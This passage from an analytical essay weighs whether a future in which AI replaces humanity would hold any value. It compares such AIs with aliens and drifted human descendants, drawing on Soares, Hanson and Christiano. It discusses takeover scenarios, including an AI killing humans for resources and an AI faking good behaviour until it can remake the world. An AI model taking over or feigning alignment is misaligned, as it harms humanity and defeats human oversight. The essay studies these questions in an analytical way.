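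On those odds, *a* stays positive unless the average Weak Dystopia is more than eight times as bad as a Pretty Good outcome is good. Many people would say it isn't. But some think preventing extreme suffering matters far more than creating happiness, and for them *a* could be negative. If it is, they should prefer an empty region to an alien one, and might even prefer a region full of squiggles, since whoever made the squiggles would keep the aliens out.

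### Aliens who lost control of their own AI

Soares's odds for aliens assume that they solved alignment, but some of the aliens' region of space would be filled by AIs from species that failed to. He "wildly" guesses that a third of technologically advanced species destroy themselves this way. If their AIs expand as readily as the surviving species do and produce nothing of value, the average value of whoever reaches our region is two thirds of what it would be if every species had succeeded, so an *a* of 0.5 would fall to 0.33.

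He admits he has little argument for the figure. He has a general sense that alignment is "hard but not that hard", and he supposes that many species are smarter or better coordinated than we are when they reach our level of technology. He is pessimistic about humanity's own chances. Someone who sees no reason to think us unusually reckless would expect other species to fail about as often as we do. If nine in ten failed, *a* would fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and whoever reached our region would usually be another misaligned AI.

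### What expansion selects for

The aliens that matter here are those that expand, and they may differ from aliens in general. In *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* (2023), Jim Buhler argues that civilizations whose values favour expansion will end up with more of the universe. Similar competition can happen within a civilization. Hanson suggested in 1998 that the colonists at the frontier will tend to be those who care most about staying there. Buhler thinks selection within civilizations is much stronger than selection between them, but it stops if a civilization fixes its values early, perhaps by building an AI that enforces them.

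Buhler applies the idea to suffering in *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*. If two groups both want to fill space with pleasure but only one minds causing suffering along the way, that group has to stop and check whether its methods cause any, which slows its expansion. The largest civilizations may therefore care little about suffering, whether their ancestors were human or alien.

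This pushes *a* towards 1, but mainly by making our descendants worse, so extinction would be a smaller loss. Buhler allows that some gap might remain, since grabby humans may be somewhat more likely than the average grabby alien to spread things like pleasure.

The effect may be weak. Buhler cites Carl Shulman's argument that beings who want to create happy lives have nearly as much reason to expand as beings who want only to expand, because they can claim the space first and decide how to use it later. Buhler replies that some precautions can't wait, since a civilization has to think about avoiding a terrible war before it meets its neighbours, and about suffering in the minds it creates for colonization before it creates them. One commenter also objects that if even mildly expansionist civilizations travel at close to the speed of light, the most expansionist gain almost nothing. That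 objection has some force in Hanson's model, where expansion is already fast.

### Are we average?

Riché treats our civilization as typical mainly because we don't know what difference ancestry makes. He also suggests that few kinds of species may be able to expand across space, which would make the species that do expand more alike.

Even if he is right, *a* need not be 1. Riché compares whatever expands from Earth with whatever expands from elsewhere, and either could be a misaligned AI. But the 1 in the loss calculation is the value of human descendants who kept control. If a third of the universe's expanders are worthless AIs and the rest are as good as those descendants, then *a* is two thirds, even though humanity is average.

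Soares would also reject the starting point. He thinks a future must meet many separate conditions to be good by cosmopolitan standards, and that a random species is unlikely to want all of them. Lukas Finnveden, whom Riché also quotes, adds that if there is no objective morality, humans are more likely to share your values because you are human. He thinks goals might also converge somewhat, but is unsure how strong the effect is.

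So the disagreement is partly about what "value" means. Someone who thinks any species would discover the same moral truths if it reflected for long enough has little reason to favour humans, and can accept something like Riché's average. But our descendants start out closer to human values than aliens do, so for someone who judges by those values, *a* is below 1. How far below depends on how much of what that person cares about would survive in a civilization that shared only some of their values.

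## Whether an AI that replaced us would value anything worthwhile

Soares would welcome a future full of strange artificial minds if they were enjoying themselves. But in a 2023 post, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says that this cosmopolitan wish is a human value and that an AI will not pick it up by default. He does not try to prove this in the post.

Soares thinks our desire for a universe with variety and wonder in it owes as much to our particular history as our taste for vanilla ice cream, which comes from accidents in our evolution. People who are relaxed about AI successors, he thinks, accept that an AI won't care about ice cream but still expect any sufficiently clever mind to want variety and wonder. He calls this a crux, because if he believed that AIs would naturally have cosmopolitan values, he would be much happier to see AI development speed up.

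He says Hanson and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, make this mistake. Sutton has asked about a future in which AIs kill everyone, "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

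### A puppet show with no audience

The same page reprints a parable from the 2023 post. An engineer doubts that an AI would be obsessed with a single thing. A colleague replies that humans would look obsessed to a machine that wanted titanium cubes, since we would fill galaxy after galaxy with happy civilizations and never spare one for cubes. The first engineer then hopes the AI's values will at least be complex. Their AI becomes superintelligent, burns everyone on Earth for fuel and takes the stars of young alien civilizations too. It fills the galaxies with puppet shows in which vaguely human figures dance, and no two of them say the same words. Nobody is watching, and the AI, which never had feelings, took itself apart long ago to make room for more shows.

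Soares wrote the parable for people who expect an AI's goals to be rich and strange rather than repetitive. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who argued with him in the comments, had described such a view. On this view, "paperclips" stands for desires that seem alien to us but are as varied as those selection gave humans. We might then feel that our positions could have been reversed, and that we owe the AI some respect. Christiano thought the parable worked mainly because the AI's values still sounded silly and the AI killed everyone.

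The parable also assumes that nothing in those galaxies feels anything. Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* treats consciousness as one of the main things an AI successor might lack, and says that losing it forever might be a total loss. If the puppets could enjoy the dance, many people would judge the story differently. So the parable shows that a future can be complex and worthless, which is enough to answer the engineer, but it gives no reason to expect such a future.

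Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that someone who welcomes unfamiliar values should still refuse to give a region of space to most minds with such values. Most possible minds are not cosmopolitan themselves, and one that reached a region first would prevent any others from arising there. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance. A diverse civilization might one day create a few minds that care nothing for variety, with safeguards, but it could not survive giving one of them absolute power.

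### Hanson's case for AIs as descendants

Hanson thinks this way of talking treats AIs as foreigners. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he writes that future human-level AIs "are not co-existing competing aliens" and are "literally our descendants". He uses "genes" to mean whatever in us shapes our behaviour and that of our descendants, and argues that for at least the last ten thousand years most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA. We want AIs to live and work among us, he says, so we are giving them tendencies to value things like laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. When they help build the next AIs, they will tend to pass these on.

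Hanson compares the fear of AI to a fear of letting anyone leave Earth. Someone might argue that space is much bigger than Earth, so people living there would eventually dominate and might kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson thinks this is a mistake because no space people exist yet, so there is no rivalry to take sides in. Whoever lives in space will be descended from people on Earth. In his view, AIs will likewise be our descendants, spreading through the space of possible minds.

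If he is right, an AI could be closer to us than any alien. Evolution may have given aliens something like friendship, but they will not have learned it from us or heard our music. *m* could then exceed *a*, in which case an AI filling our region would be better than leaving it to aliens.

Part of Hanson's argument appeals to natural selection, which he says "does not approve" of favouring one's own generation over later ones. Natural selection explains which instincts tend to last, but not what we should want. People use contraception without feeling obliged to do what natural selection favours. Hanson's broad definition of genes also makes descent a matter of degree. An AI that kept our mathematics and nothing else would be our descendant to some degree, and so would the puppet-show AI, whose dancers are based on us. AIs could therefore count as our children whether they kept much or little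 of what we care about.

Hanson's argument on that point is economic. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he expects many organizations to compete to supply AIs, with rapid but mostly gradual progress. Makers and customers would roughly choose the AIs' values, test them in unusual situations, and bear most of the losses from mistakes. They would build AIs to think and act roughly like humans, because the AIs would have to fill jobs that roughly fit humans. He grants that an AI might behave oddly in new circumstances or deceive people when it could get away with it, but says humans might too.

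Even if Hanson is right about the jobs, an AI could fill a human role without sharing the values of the people who usually do. Employers pay for conduct, and a nurse who only wants the wages may do the job for years as well as one who loves her patients, so a hospital might never find out which it had hired. Testing an AI in unusual situations helps, but no employer can test how it would behave if nobody could stop it.

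Hanson replies that economists do not see ingrained altruism as the main reason people obey the law. In his account, people obey because they expect punishment and disapproval, and because anyone who starts a violent grab for property might be the victim of the next one. The same incentives could restrain AIs with very different values. But they would restrain an AI only while it had rivals or masters to fear, so they don't bear on *m*, the value of what an AI does after it has taken over. Hanson finds such a takeover unlikely. His argument for human-like AIs assumes the competitive world he expects instead, so it gives little reason to think an AI that no longer faced competition would be human-like.

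### Would human values last without AI?

Hanson also argues that people who fear losing the future to foreign values would probably lose it anyway. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, from April 2023, he makes three assumptions:

- Human culture is very malleable.
- Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change.
- That change will become more than fifty times faster within about a century.

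Our descendants would then soon have very different values, and some of them might live alongside us and be more powerful than we are. If a single AI suddenly improved itself and took over, the change would be faster, and the AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. Our successors would also come from "metal and math" rather than "squishy bio-carbons, sex, and parenting". Hanson asks whether that last difference can really matter so much.

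Hanson does think that some machine minds are more human than others. In the first of his two Quillette essays that year, he says he sees "ems", emulations of particular human brains that would run on artificial hardware, as far more human than other kinds of AI. Ems are made of metal and math too, so they must be more human because they copy the structure of a human mind. Soares has a similar reason for expecting more from evolved aliens than from trained AIs. Both men think that a mind's origin affects what it will value, but they disagree about how much an AI inherits from us when a company trains it on human writing and tasks.

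Drift does affect the size of the loss. The earlier calculation gave our region a value of 1 if human descendants filled it. Suppose it would be worth that much if they kept values that people today could endorse on reflection, but drift would in fact leave it worth only *h*. The loss from an expanding AI is then *h* − *m*. If *h* is 0.1 and *m* is 0, the loss is a tenth of what people feared, but it is still all the value the region would have had. There would be no loss only if our descendants drifted until they were no better than the AI.

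In an essay series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds parts of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points at a real discomfort. He considers an extreme case in which future humans, even without AI, end up as foreign to us as a paperclip maximizer and build a world that is worthless by our standards. Someone who would stop an AI from building such a world seems to have the same reason to stop their own great-grandchildren, but stopping them would take a frightening amount of control over how people live and think. Yudkowsky and Soares don't want such control. They say locking civilization into 21st-century values would be dystopian, and they want people to seed the future carefully and then let it grow in its own way.

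Both sides accept change, so the question is which kinds to accept. One answer is that change is more acceptable when those who live through it can argue about it and can see afterwards why earlier generations thought as they did. Much human moral change has been like this, though conquest and forced conversion have not. Hanson relies more on adaptation. In Frank Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, which paraphrases conversations with Hanson on the subject, Hanson's most confident prediction is that our descendants will be suited to their circumstances. In a later interview on the podcast The Trajectory, he warned that humanity is losing its ability to adapt and that a more adaptive successor will probably replace the present world order. He may well be right about who will survive, but adaptation doesn't work as a test of whether the survivors are any good, since an AI that turned galaxies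 into puppet shows would be extremely well adapted.

In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) responds to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He takes their central premise to be that we can predict little about what a mind will want in other circumstances from knowing how evolution or training shaped it. He objects that if this is true in general, it also applies to human minds in a changed world, and nearly any future would be lost. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that human descendants start with human values and would have to lose them, while an AI would first have to acquire them. That is a good reason to expect *h* to be above *m*, but it doesn't guarantee that *h* is high.

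### Would an AI spare us?

Christiano's main disagreement with Soares was over a smaller hope, that an AI might take over without killing everyone. In another 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares had argued that an AI wholly indifferent to us would still have uses for the energy in the biosphere and the sun, and a reason to get rid of the one species known to be capable of building a rival superintelligence. When cars replaced horses, the horse population collapsed, and the remaining horses are kept because some people like them.

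Christiano replied that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humanity would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain from killing people, even an AI with a very faint preference for keeping them alive would spare them. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on the environment, on gods, and on strangers they mostly don't care about. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, mainly because AIs might fight one another or kill people while seizing power.

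Christiano thought a faint preference was quite likely. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even creatures that can do nothing for them. Yudkowsky had explained human kindness by listing about ten contingent features of our past, and inferred that few aliens and almost no AIs would share that kindness. Christiano argued instead that if many separate factors each add a little kindness, other species will probably have some such factors of their own, and combining many small influences makes extreme results less likely. AIs may have such factors too, since they learn to imitate humans in a setting where kindness to humans is rewarded. He could see the odds falling to 50 percent or somewhat lower, but said that a figure near zero "seems like a joke".

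Christiano found one argument on the other side compelling. Evolution shaped our ancestors' motives before they were smart enough to calculate every advantage, whereas developers keep training an AI as it gets smarter. If kindness ever reduces the AI's reward, training may eventually remove it. He thought this would happen only if kindness made the AI do worse on its training tasks.

In a follow-up Q&A with Bankless, Yudkowsky replied that a little care is as hard to produce as a lot, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 only a tiny fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. Soares developed the same objection in his exchange with Christiano. He argued that an AI could devote a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences and still ruin those people, for example by granting all their wishes when they are too unwise to use wishes safely. Soares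 doubted that even humans have the kind of care Christiano described. He might spend five dollars to give all the world's fish what they want, but he would rather spend it helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship.

Christiano thought this made kindness sound stranger than it is, because people who want to help someone usually ask, and they try something else if the person hates the idea. Soares replied that the danger was that the weaker party could accept each step in a series and end up somewhere it would never have chosen at the start.

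Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the exchange took place, questioned whether kindness to existing creatures would survive long reflection. He expected that he might end up giving no special weight to minds that already existed if he could create others that seemed better. An AI with some fondness for humans might similarly replace us with an idealized version. Christiano answered that this was a prediction about what people would conclude if they thought for long enough, and he did not believe humanity would discard 99 percent of its kindness to existing beings.

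After the exchange, Soares said he was somewhat more inclined to think that an AI would keep people around and warp them to its taste. He also agreed that an AI might plausibly store our brain states and sell them to aliens, which could improve the outlook if even one buyer cared about us.

All of this matters enormously to the people alive at the time, but it barely affects *m*. The smaller of the two spheres that Soares described holds more than a thousand trillion stars. If an AI gave humanity a trillionth of it, people would have about a thousand stars, and the AI would use the rest for whatever it wanted. Soares paid the question little attention because his main concern was what happens to the physical universe. A commenter objected that most people care more about whether their families live or die, so Soares and Yudkowsky should not tell the public that everyone will die unless they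 have good reason to believe it. That objection is sound even if Soares is right about the stars.

### What present models can show

Experiments on present models could provide some evidence of how well training passes on human values. For example, developers could train a model only to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then test whether its own conduct improves in situations unlike any in the training. If it did, the model would seem to have learned something more general than a list of approved answers. If its conduct improved only in situations that resembled the training, what it learned would seem much shallower.

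Better conduct in unfamiliar situations would count somewhat against the idea that human values cannot get into an AI at all. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that models already behave humanely in many settings, but deny that this tells us much. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also from the supplement to their book, they argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time need not be 95 percent nice. It might have any of many motives that produce nice behaviour while its options are limited, but stop producing it once the AI can remake the world. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) titled their critical reply to the book *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. That complaint has some force here, because if good behaviour now is no evidence of good values later, it is hard to say what evidence a developer could observe. Tests of how far trained values carry over to new situations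 would partly answer the complaint, since they could come out either way.

Such evidence is also hard to use for estimating *m*, because *m* describes only the cases where an AI has taken control against its makers' wishes. Better training makes those cases rarer, but it is weaker evidence of what the AI would value in the cases that remain, where something has already gone wrong with its training. The failure might be narrow, leaving an AI that is ruthless about power but still fond of music and happy children, or the AI might have been faking its good behaviour all along.

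Even if an AI shared most of our values, the future it created could be worth much less. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence with every human value except a taste for novelty, which might find the best possible day and repeat it forever. They don't expect this to happen, but use it to argue that the worth of a future may not be a sum of separate goods. An AI that lacked one of ten equally important values would still achieve nine tenths of what we could if worth were a sum, but might achieve nothing of worth if it were more like a product, because a single missing value can bring a product to zero.

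Aliens are unlikely to share all of our values either, so the same reasoning lowers *a*. Soares does put *a* low, but he also gives aliens who solved alignment more than a 40% chance of a pretty good future, which is hard to reconcile with a strict product. If aliens who know nothing of our music or jokes can still fill a galaxy with something good, an AI that learned from both might too, provided it kept some of what it learned and someone was there to enjoy the result.
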